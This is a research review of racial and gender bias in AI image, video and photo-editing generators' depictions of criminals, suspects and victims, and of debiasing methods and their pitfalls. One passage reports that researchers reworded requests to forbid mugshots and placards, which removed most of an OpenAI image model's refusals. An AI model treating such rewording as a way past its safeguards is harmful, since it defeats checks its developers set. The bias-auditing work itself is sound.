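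An adequate test would use prompts that specify the crime and the roles but nobody's appearance, such as "one person robbing another" or "a police officer arresting a suspect while the victim watches". Raters should first identify the roles from weapons, handcuffs and posture, with faces and skin hidden. Otherwise a rater who sees a Black man struggling with a white woman may assume he is the attacker, and the audit would then attribute the rater's stereotype to the generator. Pictures in which raters can't identify the roles should stay in the results as a separate category.

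The auditor can then check whether a pairing is more common than the defaults for each role would produce by themselves:

excess = P(dark offender and light victim) − P(dark offender) × P(light victim)

Suppose 60 of 100 robbery pictures show a dark-skinned offender and 70 show a light-skinned victim. If the offender's and victim's skin tones were independent, about 42 pictures would show both. If 55 do, the excess is 13 percentage points, and correcting each role separately might not remove it. Removing the excess wouldn't make the pictures fair, because 42 in 100 could still be far more than the share of real robberies with that pairing. The US victim survey could help estimate that share, since it collects information about both respondents and offenders.

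The test would also need scenes without a crime, such as one person helping another carry shopping, to show whether the pairing depends on the robbery. Some prompts should specify particular pairings and their reverse, to catch the kind of role-swapping that Malakouti and Kovashka found. This would take many pictures, because four racial groups and three roles give 64 possible combinations, and a set of 100 pictures would average fewer than two for each.

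## Video generators and photo-editing tools

In a still picture of a robbery, raters have to infer from a knife or a raised arm who is attacking whom. A video usually makes this clear by showing who acts first. If one man shoves another and the second shoves him back, the first man started the fight. Reversing the order of the shoves makes the second man the aggressor, but both versions can contain the same faces and almost the same frames. Counting the people in single frames therefore can't show which man the generator depicted as the aggressor.

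Video also shows how people move and where they are, and it often includes their voices. To depict a man beside a parked car, a generator has to supply his walk, the street and, if he speaks, his accent. If it gave a furtive walk mostly to one group, a count of faces could show equal numbers from each group and still miss the stereotype.

### What single frames leave out

Comics provide some evidence on how stories assign blame. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) asked image models to show events involving two people as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, without saying which person had a particular role, such as failing to help. They recorded whether each result gave the role to the stereotyped person, the other person or neither. In four commercial models from OpenAI and Google, 26% of photos followed the stereotype, compared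 with about 36% of storyboards and 44% of comics.

The published shares suggest that the comics contained more stereotypes mainly because more of them assigned the role to one of the two people, not because storytelling strengthens the stereotype. On average, about 62% of photos gave the role to neither person, compared with 18% of comics. Among the pictures that did assign the role, the share following the stereotype fell from roughly 69% in photos to 54% in comics. Video may produce more stereotypes for the same reason, since it also has to show what happened.

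The pictures could also make one person's behavior seem more excusable than another's. In the stories, a truck driver who failed to help was shown as confused or incompetent, while an optometrist who failed to help was shown as busy. Park, Min and colleagues give this as an example, not as a measure of how often it happens. A crime video could likewise show one thief as desperate and another as greedy.

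Standard tests of generated sound don't measure the demographics of the speakers. *VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores models that generate sound and video together, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Its 15 measures cover qualities such as clear speech, lip movements and realistic noise. A model could score well on all of them even if it gave every suspect the same accent.

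In The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026), someone's appearance was inconsistent between frames in about a third of the videos from four commercial generators. That was a large improvement on tests in late 2024, but a single frame still may not represent the whole clip.

Cai and colleagues had three models label gender and ethnicity in 16 frames per video and combined the labels by majority vote. In early trials, using fewer frames made the labels much less stable. They also criticise earlier audits for counting identities without recording what people were doing. Their method labels only the main character, which works for a video of a person baking but not for a mugging, where both the attacker and the victim matter. None of their 42 verbs describes a crime, though "hit" and "kick" come close.

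### An association test of Sora

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, measured bias in OpenAI's video generator without relying on a count of faces. The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. VEAT replaces reaction times with similarities between embeddings:

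1. The researchers generated 30 five-second clips for each concept. Clips of people showed a face on a grey background. Pleasant clips came from words such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones from words such as "filth" and "murder".
2. They used CLIP to turn 20 frames from each clip into embeddings, then averaged these into one embedding per clip.
3. For each clip of a person, they calculated its average similarity to the pleasant clips and subtracted its average similarity to the unpleasant clips.
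4. They compared the average scores of two groups and divided the gap by the spread of the scores.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

s(v) = mean cos(v, a) − mean cos(v, b)

d = (mean s for group X − mean s for group Y) / σ

Here v is a clip of a person, a and b are the pleasant and unpleasant clips, and cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. σ is the standard deviation of both groups' scores combined. If clips of white people scored 0.04 on average, clips of Black people scored 0.01 and σ was 0.03, d would be 1. By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large effect. With two groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2.

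| Closer to pleasant clips | Closer to unpleasant clips | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| White people | Black people | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| White men | Black men | 1.41 |
| Black women | White men | 1.35 |
| Black women | White women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The racial gap is large among men, but there is none among women. This helps to rule out the simple explanation that the unpleasant clips were dark and CLIP matched them with darker skin. If that were the main cause, Black women should also have scored well below white women. The gap among men is relevant to depictions of crime because generators mostly draw offenders as men. But these prompts specified race, so the scores measure how Sora depicted each group, not whom it would depict as a criminal. Also, only three of the 30 unpleasant clips came from the word "murder".

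Sun and colleagues then tested prompts for 17 jobs and seven academic awards that didn't specify race or gender. For each job, they measured whether the clips were closer to Sora's clips of white or Black people, and of men or women. The scores correlated with US workforce figures at 0.93 for the share of men and 0.83 for the share of white workers. For the awards, the correlations with past winners were 0.88 for gender and 0.99 for race. The 0.99 correlation depends heavily on the Nobel Peace Prize, the only one of the seven awards with more than a few Black winners.

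A high correlation shows that Sora put the jobs in roughly the same order as the workforce figures, but the shares could still differ. Sora's depictions leaned towards white people by an average d of 0.93 for jobs stereotyped as white and 0.27 for jobs stereotyped as Black. The slight lean in the second group isn't obviously a skew, because most people who do those jobs are white. For example, 55% of US security guards are white and 28% are Black.

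The test can also miss an obvious default. Viewers saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips for each of three jobs (doctor, engineer and software developer), yet the gender scores were small or moderate. For doctors, d was −0.04, close to zero, probably because CLIP responded to their clothing as well as their faces. When the researchers compared the clips with clips of male and female doctors instead of men and women in general, d rose above 0.8. Handcuffs or a prison uniform could hide a default for offenders in the same way, so an audit should count the people from each group as well as measure associations.

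### When a debiasing prompt overshoots

Sun and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompts for jobs and awards: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version replaced "output" with "response". Both versions shifted the clips towards depicting women and Black people, whatever the starting point. For jobs stereotyped as male or white, the shift brought the scores close to zero.

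For some other jobs, it went too far. Clips of nurses and elementary school teachers already leaned female and became more so. For the Nobel Peace Prize, a slight lean towards women grew from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, depending on the wording. Clips of janitors, postal workers and security guards went from leaning slightly white to leaning Black, though white people are the majority in all three jobs.

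The abstract describes janitor and postal worker as jobs already strongly associated with the group. That is true of the stereotype, but Sora's original clips tended to show people outside the group. The result still shows that a general request for fairness can shift depictions in one direction regardless of the original mix. If a video generator already depicted most criminals as Black men, the same request might add more of them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

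VEAT would need changes before it could test a crime scene. It averages a clip's frames, which discards their order, so a clip and its reverse get the same score. Sun and colleagues say the averaging works because their clips have plain backgrounds and little movement. In a smaller test with richer scenes, such as a lawyer presenting evidence, human labels generally agreed with the original results. That supports the findings for jobs, of which security guard was the closest to policing, but it doesn't show whether VEAT could tell an attacker from a victim.

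### Counts of people in generated videos

WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports a simpler test of a version of Sora that preceded Sora 2. Reporters examined 250 videos, ten from each of 25 prompts. All ten flight attendants were women, and none of the pilots were. Ten out of ten gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 100%, so the result shows a strong default but doesn't establish that it is total.

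The videos also differed in facial expression and setting. In the job videos, half the women smiled and none of the men did. Eight of the ten gay couples appeared at home, while nine of the straight couples were in a park. Audits of AI-generated suspects should record these details too.

Sora also sometimes depicted people as a different race from the one requested. When WIRED asked for a couple with one Black and one white partner, half the videos showed two Black people, one in a white shirt and the other in a black one. The prompt "a white person running" produced a Black runner in white clothes in four of ten videos. A user who specified the races of an officer and a suspect could therefore have received a different pairing.

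Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* is a larger comparison, with data from October 2025. Kapwing sells video-editing software and offers several companies' video models through it, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its researchers asked Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo for videos containing up to 25 people in a given job, then recorded each person's apparent gender and race. White people made up 77% of the people in high-paying jobs and 54% in low-paying ones.

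Of the jobs in the report, judge is the closest to criminal justice. According to LawNext's *AI Video Tools Depict Lawyers and Judges as Women at Far Lower Rates than Real Life* (2026), women's share of judges in the videos was 9.19% (probably percentage points) below the real figure. Black, Latino and Asian people made up 49% of the judges in the videos, compared with an estimated 25% or less of actual state and federal judges. They made up 18% of the lawyers in the videos, compared with 23% in reality, so video generators don't make every courtroom role whiter.

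These percentages may rest on very few videos. Kapwing doesn't give the number of people or videos behind each figure, but 21.62% women among lawyers would fit 16 women out of 74, and 89.16% men among chief executives would fit 74 men out of 83. Those counts would mean about 20 people per generator, who could all appear in one video. People in the same video aren't independent results, because one run of the model produced them all, so four crowded videos would be much weaker evidence of a default than 80 separate ones.

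### No audit of crime scenes, and several retired products

None of the prompts that WIRED or Kapwing names asks for a criminal, a victim or a police officer. There seems to be no audit of who appears in generated videos of robberies, arrests or other crime scenes. Fake arrest videos can't substitute for an audit, because their makers usually choose whom to depict. A suitable audit would record who acts first, who gets hurt and who speaks, and would count each clip as one result.

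Some products in the existing tests are no longer available. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24, 2026 as the end date for developer access. The Information's later report, *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, suggests that Sora may return. Google has replaced Veo 3 with Veo 3.1 and also offers a newer model, Gemini Omni. Kling and Hailuo remain in use, and dantaylorwatt's *AI video supertest* includes Kling 3.0 and Hailuo 2.3. The Sora results are useful as history and as a guide to method, but they can't establish what current video generators do.

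### Making a face look criminal

Photo-editing tools start from an existing face, so researchers can see what the model changes to make someone look like a criminal. *Physiognomy Revisited*, published in October 2026, tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. It used AI-generated faces to avoid altering pictures of real people. Every request specified a race and asked for a person with or without a criminal record. A second version of the requests asked for a thriller character who would turn out to be innocent or to have a record.

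Both models carried out more than 97% of these requests. OpenAI's model had refused far more often before the researchers changed the wording to forbid mugshots and placards. The change seems to have removed most of the refusals, though the study may not have counted them the same way each time. If the change did remove them, the wording or the mugshot style triggered the safeguard more than the idea that a criminal record shows in a face.

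To check whether the edits followed a pattern, the researchers used a *separability test*. They trained a classifier to tell the "innocent" pictures from the "criminal" ones, then tested it on an equal number of each. If the request made no consistent difference, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time. As a control, they split each set in two and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. Those classifiers scored between 43% and 54%, close to chance.

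| Request | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without a criminal record, original wording | 83% | 97% | 54% |
| Same request, mugshots and placards forbidden | 77% | 86% | not reported |
| Thriller character | 71% | 87% | 61% |

The scores are averages over three runs, with margins of up to 13 percentage points either way. Even so, both commercial models scored clearly above chance on every request. Qwen, the open-weight model, did not score clearly above chance on the original request and only just did on the thriller. A model that can edit faces therefore does not necessarily produce a consistent "criminal look".

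The 97% score is the least informative, partly because of the placards. The uneven refusals may also have left fewer Black faces in the criminal set than in the innocent one, and a classifier could have used that difference. The later requests mostly avoid this problem because very few were refused.

These scores show that the models gave "criminals" a consistent look, which may come from expression, grooming, clothing, lighting, skin tone or a mixture of these. They don't show that the models made criminals darker, because a classifier could separate the sets perfectly whether a model only added a scowl to every "criminal" or only darkened every face. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the pictures, so it isn't known whether viewers would notice the difference.

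A *residual cue* is a stereotyped feature that remains after a correction has balanced race or gender. A set of suspects with equal numbers from every racial group could still show only unshaven, scowling men. The requests in *Physiognomy Revisited* specified the same races in both conditions, but the commercial models still made the sets look different. This is a good reason to check corrections to still images for more than the number of people in each group.

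The study ran further checks on its other main subject, requests to make people look gay or straight. When the researchers cropped those pictures to the face, accuracy stayed at about 85%, so the background was not the main cue. When they kept only faces with fairly neutral expressions, accuracy fell to 72%, still well above chance. They did not report these checks for requests to make people look criminal. Measuring skin tone before and after those edits would show whether they darkened it.

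The results also don't show how often the models would edit a real person's photograph to make them look like a criminal. In a small test that used 100 real photographs and the requests about sexual orientation, OpenAI's model refused 21% and Google's refused 3%. A separate problem arises when police enhance photographs of suspects, because an invented detail could point to the wrong person.

The main experiments ran from December 2025 to early January 2026, and an informal repeat as late as August found similar behaviour. Google's model may have been shut down by the time the study appeared, since Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates This Fall* (2026) gave its shutdown date as October 2. Balestri ran the neutral prompts on the same model, so a crime audit of Google's current image generator would need a new baseline as well as new pictures of suspects.

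## Controlled tests of prompt rewriting and other corrections

Researchers have tried to correct demographic defaults by rewriting prompts, retraining image models and adjusting embeddings. Most of these methods can even out the people shown for the prompts that their makers chose. But an even count doesn't show whether a method has fixed the skew or only hidden it. Four checks help to tell the difference:

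- Reword the prompt without adding demographic detail, for example from "a criminal" to "a person arrested last night". If the skew returns, the correction worked only for certain wording.
- Switch the correction off. If the skew returns, the image model still links the word with the group.
- Ask for several people, such as an officer and a suspect. A method that balances portraits may still give each role to the same group every time.
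- Compare clothing, expression and setting once the count is even, to find any residual cues.

A method that fails one of these checks can still be useful, because viewers see only the finished picture. But the hidden skew can come back if a developer replaces the rewriter or someone runs the image model without it.

### One rule with opposite effects

Suppose a developer adds "dark-skinned" to half of all prompts that mention a person, and the image model always follows it. Without the rule, 10 of 100 pictures of a CEO would show someone with dark skin. With it, 50 do so by instruction and 5 of the other 50 do so by default, which makes 55%. If 70% of the pictures for "a criminal" already showed dark-skinned people, the same rule raises that to 50 + 35, or 85%. In general, if a fraction a of the prompts gets the descriptor:

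new share = a + (1 − a) × old share

| Prompt | Dark-skinned before | After | Distance from 50% before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 10% | 55% | 40 points | 5 points |
| Criminal | 70% | 85% | 20 points | 35 points |
| Average | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 20 points |

The average distance from an even split falls even though the pictures of criminals get worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would record an improvement.

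A better rule adds "dark-skinned" to half the prompts and "light-skinned" to the other half. If the model follows both descriptors, each set comes out 50% dark-skinned. If it follows "dark-skinned" but ignores "light-skinned", the results return to 55% and 85%. Real corrections can also push results in one direction, as the request for unbiased output did with Sora's videos of janitors and security guards.

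### Suspects with skin tones chosen in advance

Nizam and Davis give every picture a descriptor. Their system queries a language model for demographic statistics about the prompt, then divides the pictures among groups in those proportions. When it finds no reliable statistics, it divides them equally among the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Nizam and Davis deliberately use the equal split for crime prompts too, arguing that arrest records reflect policing patterns and other systemic factors and so aren't an appropriate target.

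One test used two crime prompts, "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record", both worded as requests for a headshot. For each prompt, the researchers made 50 uncorrected and 50 corrected pictures with Realistic Vision v5.1, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. The uncorrected pictures leaned towards the darker half of the skin-type scale. In the corrected set, each skin type's share was within two percentage points of 16.7%.

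Few before-and-after tests use crime prompts, so this one is valuable. But the skin types were evenly represented mostly because the system assigned eight or nine of the 50 pictures to each of the six types before the model drew anything. The result shows that the model followed requests for particular skin tones. Without those requests, the same model still drew darker suspects.

A quota also requires more than one picture. Someone who wants a single picture of a suspect for an article will get one skin type, and the shares will even out only if the system keeps count across users or picks a skin type at random each time. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that they didn't check whether the descriptors also changed clothing, setting or expression.

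### Rival methods on occupations

Nizam and Davis also compared their system with three older methods, using the same image model and 30 occupations but no crime prompts. EntiGen comes from *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), which reported that adding a phrase such as "irrespective of gender" could greatly change who appears. ITI-GEN learns an embedding for each group from reference photographs and attaches it to the prompt. Fair Diffusion steers the image towards a chosen group during generation, without changing the prompt.

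The table gives the squared alignment error from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, so lower is better.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |

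EntiGen made 77–93% of the people dark-skinned, depending on the status of the job. Fair Diffusion reduced the error for high- and moderate-status jobs but nearly doubled it for low-status ones. The model already tended to draw dark-skinned people in low-status jobs, and the correction strengthened that tendency, much as the rule in the worked example did for criminals.

These results don't show how the three methods would change pictures of suspects. The low-status jobs are the best available guide because their images, like those from the crime prompts, were skewed toward darker skin before correction. The occupations included police officer, security guard and judge, but the comparison combines their results with those for other jobs of similar status. The image model is also old, and a newer one might follow descriptors more evenly.

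Nizam and Davis attribute the overshoot to training captions. They argue that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so "dark" has a strong effect on the picture and "light" has little. This can't explain the whole overshoot. Before correction, fewer than 2% of the people in high-status jobs had dark skin. If half the prompts had asked for dark skin and the rest had changed nothing, that share would have risen to about 51%, but it reached 78%. Perhaps EntiGen's added text mentioned skin colour in every prompt and so pushed every picture towards dark skin. Nizam and Davis's crime test also suggests that "light" can have an effect, because about a third of the corrected suspects had one of the two lightest skin types, although the uncorrected prompts tended to produce suspects with dark skin.

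### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also generate the additions to a prompt. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, René Peinl used ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral to rewrite prompts for three image models and generated four pictures for each combination. For job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of people who weren't white rose from 25% to between 47% and 57%.

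The crime prompts gave odder results. SDXL had drawn four Black men for "thug", and Mistral's rewriting produced four white men, which reversed the stereotype without adding variety. ChatGPT's rewriting produced a more mixed set, with a woman in a gang-like outfit, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in a dark alley, but the outfit, mask and hood still mark people as criminals by how they dress. For "terrorist", one of Claude's prompts added a hacker, but the other three failed to produce meaningful pictures. With only four pictures per combination, these results can illustrate possible effects of rewriting but can't establish how often they occur.

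The rewriters also failed to anticipate some defaults. None of them expected "an emotional person" to produce mostly women, so they varied age and ethnicity and did little about gender. Dai and colleagues measured how much this kind of knowledge matters. They rewrote the neutral prompts in their benchmark and drew new pictures with Qwen-Image. They combined the benchmark's stereotype score b, from 0 to 5, with a judgement of whether the picture still showed the requested scene (Y = 1 if it did, 0 if not):

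S = 100 × average of Y(1 − b/5)

A picture with a stereotype score of 3 gets 40 points if it shows the right scene and zero if it doesn't. This stops a method from scoring well by producing pictures of something else.

| What the rewriter knew about the stereotype | Stereotype score | Pictures showing the scene | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Nothing | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
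| The closest match from a list | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| The prompt's own stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |

When the rewriter had no information about the stereotype, it changed "a mover helping with relocation" to a professional mover in work attire, which does not address the gender default. It added "regardless of gender" when it was given that information. The closest match from the list was the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When a different model scored a sample of the pictures, even the fully informed rewriting no longer raised S significantly, so the gain in the last row is uncertain.

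A language model will probably recognise the stereotype in "a terrorist" but may miss the one in "someone waiting outside a closed shop at night". The second prompt doesn't mention a crime, though the picture might suggest one.

### Masks and refusals

For "terrorist", Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux drew masked figures, which Peinl calls an elegant solution. The mask helps someone illustrating an article about an attack by an unknown person, because the picture doesn't point to any ethnic group.

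But even when a figure is masked, the hands, the skin around the eyes, the clothing and a desert or city background can still suggest where the person comes from, and viewers may imagine the face they expect. Researchers could test this by asking people to guess the ethnicity of the masked figures. If most answered "Middle Eastern", the stereotype would persist despite the mask. Researchers should also prompt the same models for "a terrorist in a police photograph", where a mask is unlikely, and record the apparent ethnicity of the figures.

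A mask also suits some crime prompts much better than others. For "a person suspected of a crime", it would make someone who is only a suspect look guilty.

Another option is to refuse the prompt. *Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that blocks requests it judges extremely harmful. The system also assigns a random gender, race and age when the prompt leaves them out, and can edit people's appearance in the finished image. It blocked more requests on a list of prompts that included "a terrorist", which its developers present as a sign of reliability. In their user study, some participants thought it was right to refuse certain requests outright.

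Blocking a prompt prevents both stereotyped and balanced pictures. Counting refusals as a correction for the skew would be misleading, because the filter leaves the image model unchanged. A user who still wants the picture can try a generator without the filter.

### Twelve retrained versions, picked at random

AlDahoul and colleagues retrained SDXL to make SDXL-Inc ("Inc" is short for "inclusive"). For each combination of six races and two genders, they generated pictures of people in 21 professions and used them to train a small set of extra weights. For each new picture, SDXL-Inc randomly picks one of the 12 sets, such as the one for Black women. The odds can follow any target distribution, and the researchers used equal odds.

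A test of SDXL-Inc, a retrained version of SDXL, used 10,000 pictures each for "criminal" and "terrorist", neither of which had appeared in the retraining. SDXL had produced mostly Black criminals and no white terrorists. SDXL-Inc showed the six races much more evenly, and about half the people were women. A sample this large is much stronger evidence than four or 50 pictures, and the results show that retraining on ordinary jobs can also change the pictures a model produces for crime words.

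They also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 checks whether a job prompt mentions race or gender and adds a random one if it doesn't. For security guards, the two methods gave almost the same counts.

| Security guards | SDXL | SDXL-Inc | GPT-4 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.5% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| White | 7.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| Women | 0.1% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

The counts are similar because both methods choose the person's race and gender at random before drawing starts, so the word "guard" no longer has much influence on either. GPT-4 was instructed to check whether the prompt included a profession, so the rule as written might have no effect on a prompt such as "a criminal". AlDahoul and colleagues suggest replacing "profession" with "person" to widen the rule.

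A lottery leaves the association between a crime word and a group in SDXL's original weights, so switching off the add-ons would bring back the mostly Black criminals. Removing the association would instead make SDXL draw criminals with roughly the same mix as it draws for "a person", which was 47% white, 33% Black and 65% men, rather than equal shares of six races. A developer who wants equal shares therefore has to change the general default as well as the effect of the crime word.

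The pictures used to retrain SDXL-Inc may also have passed on stereotypes, because they came from SDXL, which drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothing. SDXL-Inc could draw criminals of each race equally often and still make the Middle Eastern ones look alike. AlDahoul and colleagues built a separate model, SDXL-Div, to make faces within each race more varied, and trained it on real photographs. On their measure, the average similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41. The published results for "criminal" come only from SDXL-Inc.

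### When the wording changes

Corrections often weaken on prompts unlike those used to develop them. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained ITI-GEN on their six races, and it gave a nearly even mix for "a photo of a person". They then tried five prompts that were more elaborate, such as a mechanic with a guitar and a trainer with a pet tiger. For four of the five, at least 40% of the pictures showed white people. ITI-GEN drew the intended race in an average of 50% of these pictures, compared with 76% for SDXL-Inc. In Nizam and Davis's test, ITI-GEN instead drew too many dark-skinned people, so a result from one model and set of prompts may not hold for another.

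Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for such failures systematically. They had a language model write prompts that didn't mention gender or race, and used classifiers attached to the image model to steer it towards words that would skew the pictures. For each prompt, their search maximised:

log P(prompt) + λ log P(group | prompt)

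The left-hand term favours natural wording, the right-hand term favours pictures of the chosen group, and λ sets the balance between them. The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions of it. The table shows the average share of men.

| Prompts | Uncorrected | Retrained | Corrected during drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Prompts from a language model, no search | 69% | 59% | 44% |
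| Prompts from the search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The uncorrected model's results looked gender-balanced on the standard prompts only because jobs that leaned male and jobs that leaned female cancelled out. The retrained version's balance did not depend on this, but its results drifted back towards men when the prompts changed. Its race results shifted even on the language model's ordinary prompts, without the search. The share of white people rose from 28% on the standard prompts to 48% on the ordinary ones, and the share of Black people fell from 23% to 13%. An even mix of four groups would give 25% each.

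The new prompts also included different jobs, so the change may not be due to wording alone. But users will also enter jobs and phrases that a developer didn't test. In the uncorrected model, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Crime prompts tend to include similar details, such as a tense expression or a dark street, and a correction tested only on "a criminal" might fail when they are added.

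Some methods also work with detailed prompts. Park and colleagues built FairPro, which has the language model inside an image generator identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new system prompt to counter them. It reduced bias at four levels of detail, from a bare job title to a long description, with almost no loss on a standard test of image quality. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) shifts the prompt's embedding towards a chosen group before FLUX generates the image, and reports that this works with more varied and descriptive prompts. Both tests used occupations, so neither shows whether the methods would work on prompts about suspects.

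### Several people, and the cues that remain

None of these studies reports a corrected crime scene with an offender and a victim. SDXL-Inc might handle such a scene poorly because each set of weights comes from pictures of one race and gender. A robbery drawn with the "Asian women" weights would tend to show an Asian woman robbing another Asian woman. Across many pictures, the groups would appear equally often in each role, but almost no robbery would involve people of different races. That avoids a biased pairing, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a picture of a racially mixed group.

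Adding descriptors separately for each person would allow more combinations, as long as the image model attached each descriptor to the right person. Malakouti and Kovashka's finding that models reversed who was chasing whom is a reason to check this. A rewriter can also change the number of people. Some of the language models in Peinl's test turned "a photo of X" into "a photo of a diverse group of X", which adds variety by ignoring the request for one person.

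Residual cues are easier to test, but these studies didn't measure them for crime prompts. Suppose a corrected set has 50 dark-skinned and 50 light-skinned suspects, and 30 of the dark-skinned suspects and 10 of the light-skinned ones wear hoods. The set is balanced by skin tone but still makes dark-skinned suspects look more threatening. An auditor would find the difference by counting hoods, scowls, weapons and handcuffs separately for each group.

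Adding a descriptor might even create such cues. Park and colleagues found that specifying one attribute, such as gender, increased the measured bias in the others. A rewriter that adds "woman" to a crime prompt could therefore correct the gender count but make the people shown younger or more often white.

### Should a generator show more women and minorities as criminals?

Peinl argues that diversity shouldn't mean showing underrepresented groups in negative roles more often than statistics support. The example is women, who make up 18% of people sentenced in Germany and 5.6% of those in jail. By that standard, SDXL-Inc's roughly equal split of male and female criminals introduces a new error by suggesting that women commit far more crime than the records show. One of the four thugs in ChatGPT's set is a woman, and that 25% share is also above both figures, though the only lower share possible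 in a set of four pictures is zero.

Nizam and Davis chose equal shares of skin types for their crime prompts because they don't trust arrest records as a target. They don't claim that equal shares are correct. An equal split is easier to defend for skin tone than for gender, because most people would accept that men commit more violent crime, whereas racial gaps in the records partly reflect policing and sentencing.

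If official figures justify drawing few female criminals, as Peinl argues, the same reasoning would justify drawing Black Americans among prisoners at well above their share of the population. Accepting the figures for gender but rejecting them for race requires a judgement about why each gap exists.

A developer could instead diversify pictures of doctors and judges but leave minorities out of crime pictures. This would avoid repeating the most harmful stereotypes, and it may be the least bad choice for a single picture that thousands of people will see. But it would make white men the default criminals, as with Mistral's four thugs, and misrepresent crime in a different way. Someone would also have to decide which prompts count as negative.

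The effect of any demographic target for crime prompts depends on who appears in the generator's other pictures. Suppose users ask for 900 pictures of "a person" and 100 of "a criminal". The generator draws equal shares of four races for "a criminal", but for "a person" it draws 90% white people and 2% Black people. Of its 43 pictures of Black people, 25, or 58%, will show criminals, compared with 3% of its pictures of white people. If it drew equal shares for both prompts, 10% of the pictures of each group would show criminals.

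## Diversity measures in commercial products

OpenAI and Google have changed their image generators to show a wider range of people. Neither company's published documents about these changes report the demographics of the people shown for the prompts "a criminal", "a suspect" or "a police officer". The examples are mostly occupations and everyday activities, so readers can't tell from them whether the changes affected pictures of crime.

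### OpenAI's measures, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI announced its first measure in July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't give the percentages before or after, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

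The company didn't explain the technique, but users soon found evidence of how it worked. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that users gave DALL·E 2 unfinished prompts such as "a sign that spells" and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". A press report in the AI Incident Database describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, which produced signs reading "BLACK" and "FEMALE". Most likely, the system had added those words to the end of the prompt and the model treated them as the text for the sign.

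OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriter to describe more diverse people. It then scored several versions of the rewriter on whether they added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what mix. The scores rate the rewritten text, not the pictures. The untuned rewriter scored 60.8, the tuned one 64.0, and a version with a second rewriting step 77.1. OpenAI released the tuned version without the second step, citing speed among other reasons.

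The system card also shows that specifying one person's race can change how another person in the picture looks. One prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist. When it called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect on her. A rewriter that specified only the officer's race could therefore also change the suspect's apparent race, but only for some groups. The card does include scenes of a handcuffed man leaving a burning building and two men chasing a woman, but OpenAI used them to test for misleading and sexualised images, not to examine the demographics of the people shown.

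OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures comparing images from DALL·E 3 with those from the newer image generation in GPT-4o, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts showing more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts showing more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
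| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Showing more than one race in 20 tries is an easy test to pass. A generator that drew a white person 95% of the time would pass it on about 64% of prompts. Entropy is more informative. For two genders, where p is the share of men, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy (H) is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. A 79% share of men gives 0.74, far above the 0.27 that OpenAI reports for GPT-4o. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, most prompts produced mostly one gender, but some favoured men and others women, so the combined total was more balanced. Similarly, a model that always drew thieves as men and victims as women would score 0 on each prompt but higher on the combined images.

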